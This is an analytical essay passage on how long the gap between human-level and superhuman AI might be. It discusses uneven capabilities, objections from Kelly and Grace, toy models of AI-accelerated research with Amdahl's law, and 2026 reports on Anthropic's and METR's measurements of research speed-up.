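The idea of a step from human-level to superhuman intelligence assumes that a machine will at some point be at human level. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a clear point at which this happens. Placing a system with very uneven abilities on one scale requires deciding how much each ability counts, and for any formula that produces a score, an equally plausible one produces a very different score. They also agree with Susan Schneider that a machine could become superintelligent without ever resembling a normal person in what it can and can't do.

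A made-up timetable shows what unevenness does to the gap between human level and superhuman intelligence.

| Skill | Machines become competent | Machines outdo the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2024 | 2027 |
| Office work | 2029 | 2032 |
| Judging what other people know | 2031 | 2033 |

The first human-level system arrives in 2031, when the last skill reaches a competent standard. It has by then been superhuman at mathematics for four years. If we require superhuman performance at every skill, that arrives in 2033, so the gap is two years, although two of the three skills took three years to cross. In general, if machines become competent at skill $i$ in year $c_i$ and outdo the best people at it in year $b_i$, then

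$$\text{gap} = \max_i b_i - \max_i c_i.$$

The second gap can't last longer than the slowest skill takes to cross the human range, and it may be much shorter. In a jagged system, the second gap looks small partly because so much of the work is done during the first. Its length depends on the last few skills. If one of them progresses like Go, the gap could last decades, and if they all progress like recent mathematics, it could last a few years.

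The practical effects could come before either date. A system that was superhuman at AI research but very bad at understanding its colleagues would not count as human-level, yet it could speed up work on all the abilities it still lacked.

### Is there one quantity to increase?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, thinks the idea of being smarter than humans is meaningless. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which humans can't do. In his view, intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and an AI with a new mixture of them would think differently from us but wouldn't be smarter.

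But a machine can be superhuman even if intelligence has no single scale. If it does every task on a list better than the best person, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. People and squirrels are hard to rank because each is better than the other at some tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale, but they still think one system can have more general intelligence than another, meaning that it achieves more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments.

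Kelly's better argument is that engineers always face trade-offs. Machines beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical, and he expects the same of thinking machines. The analogy is weaker for software. A crane can't also be a scalpel because each needs a different body, but one computer can run both a theorem checker and a route planner, and a language model can use either. General models have also done well without much specialisation. The same networks translate, write programs and prove theorems.

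Kelly asks, too, why we assume that the limit of intelligence lies far beyond us, when we might already be at the maximum. In chess we clearly are not. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gives the ratings in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* as 3,545 for the program Stockfish and 2,839 for Carlsen. The rating system predicts a player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half, as

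$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{player}})/400}}.$$

For Carlsen that is about 0.017 points per game, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, two careful children always draw, and no machine can play better than they do. Each field may have its own limit on how well anyone or anything can perform.

### What more thinking can't supply

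Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks some useful tasks have little headroom, meaning room to improve on human performance. For example, people have already found most of what makes a fork useful. Brilliant machine prosecutors would face brilliant machine defence lawyers, so trials might end much as they do now. The weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If those errors doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by less than a week, and thinking harder about the same measurements would not remove the errors.

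Other fields have plenty left to discover, but thinking alone isn't enough to discover it. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He says no mind could work out how cells age by reading today's scientific papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Lee gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament.

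When Lee raised this problem, Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer can choose designs that need less testing. Many molecular structures may do the same job, and the designer can pick one that works even if some measurements are a little off, much as toy bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This seems right, but if Edison could have ruled out 1,500 of the materials by theory, he would still have had to try the remaining 100. Lee thinks good ideas are a small part of the work of invention, and most of the rest would need people's cooperation.

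In 2023, Lee also expected machines to level off near human performance on many tasks. A physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading another 180, and Lee thought an AI would likewise stop improving once it had absorbed what people know. Models have since proved mathematical results that people had not, because in mathematics a system can produce new knowledge by reasoning and check it with software. Lee's prediction is more likely to hold in medicine or engineering, where new knowledge has to come from experiments.

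Lee also expects unpublished knowledge to keep power widely spread. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. Rocket companies know things about rockets that appear in no public text, so Lee expects the best AI for designing rockets to come from them or their partners. But firms are now giving AI agents access to their files, and a supplier whose model worked inside thousands of companies might see more of this scattered knowledge than any planner did, if the companies allowed it.

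Grace also argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. The arrival of John von Neumann, perhaps the quickest mathematician of his time, did not drastically shorten it, and a slightly cleverer machine presumably would not have either.

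Grace allows an exception where results depend on a few of the best people. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first machine to solve a ten has outdone all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematicians. Astra's proofs look like an example. Where results depend on the number of workers, running more copies of a system can add workers. Grace accepts that a set of systems more capable than a large population could make great progress. The number of copies the world's computers can run would then limit progress more than how clever each copy is.

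Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, as evidence that intelligence matters less than some people think. That advantage is modest, but the estimate only measures pay, and intelligent people's discoveries may be worth far more than that to everyone else.

None of this shows that superhuman intelligence is hard to build. Lee thinks it entirely possible that machines will eventually surpass people at almost all mental tasks, but disputes how quickly that will happen and whether one system could take over. Even a machine that fully met the definition might have to wait five years for clinical trial results. These objections affect the size of the second gap mainly where the machine needs such results to improve.

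### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI research depends less on slow experiments than medicine does, since most of its experiments run on computers. This is why I. J. Good's idea, that an intelligent machine could design a better one, matters so much to the second gap. Whether the process speeds up or dies away depends on two numbers. Let each new generation of models make research $k$ times as fast, and let the next improvement of the same size take $h$ times as much work, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the first generation takes time $T$, the generation after $n$ further rounds takes

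$$T \left(\frac{h}{k}\right)^n.$$

With made-up values of $T$ = 12 months, $k$ = 2 and $h$ = 1.5, successive generations take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. Under the formula, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. That is impossible, so a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would have to slow progress. With $k$ = 1.5 and $h$ = 2, they take 12, 16, 21 and 28 months. AI speeds up research in this second case too, but not enough to stop each generation from taking longer than the last.

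Anthropic has published the most about its own position. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's figure for August, which it released in September. Anthropic's figure for February was under 1%. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The rise is striking, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Claude may be leading the quarter of the work that was easiest to hand over.

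Anthropic was more cautious about speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

In November, METR published its own report on Anthropic. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An index of Anthropic's own tests showed a 1.9-fold increase in speed. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

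The two reports are closer than they seem, because their figures are based on different comparisons. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic had said it did not yet see a doubling, and 1.7 is still below that.

Some Anthropic employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, a few estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. People may overestimate such things, but there is also a reason why individual gains don't carry over to the whole company. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

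$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole system. If 45% of the work went 12 times as fast, the whole would go only 1.7 times as fast, and even if that 45% took no time, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this limit because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

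There is reason to doubt METR's estimate of a doubling, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, where models have improved most, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the removed material was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

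Even if we knew that research had become exactly twice as fast, we couldn't tell which of the two cases we are in, because the speedup is little evidence of how much harder the next improvement will be. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mostly as assistants, and in McCandlish's summary of its view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also saw signs that the work models do without human help could soon matter more. Taking people out of the slowest steps would relax the limit that Amdahl's law imposes, and $k$ could then rise sharply.

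The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. Progress could stall, AI could keep making research more efficient while people choose its direction, or models could develop their successors entirely by themselves. Anthropic places itself on the second path and thinks a stall is unlikely because its curves have not flattened. This is fairly weak evidence, since growth towards a ceiling can look exponential for a long time. In the standard S-curve, a quantity at 10% of its ceiling still has 90% of its original percentage growth rate.

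### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasts of the second gap differ partly because they use different start and end points. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts with programs that do the work of an AI company's best programmers, only faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, these programs appear in March 2027 and lead within about nine months to a system much better than the best people at every mental task. But the starting point is superhuman performance at one skill, programming, that is especially useful for AI research, so the forecast depends on a strong feedback effect.

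Surveys of AI researchers have used a different starting point, the time when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than doing the tasks competently. In a 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of that point.

A small change in a question's wording can also move estimates of the first gap by decades. A survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69 years between them suggest that many respondents had no settled view. Both surveys also predate most of the advances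 described here.

The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, on whether scaling would be enough, gave no dates, so even respondents who doubted that it would be could agree with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told Kelly that he was still comfortable with 2029 for machines comparable to the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Kurzweil also told him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more complexity. If that holds above the human level, $h$ is large, and human-level machines would have to speed up research greatly just to keep progress at its present pace.
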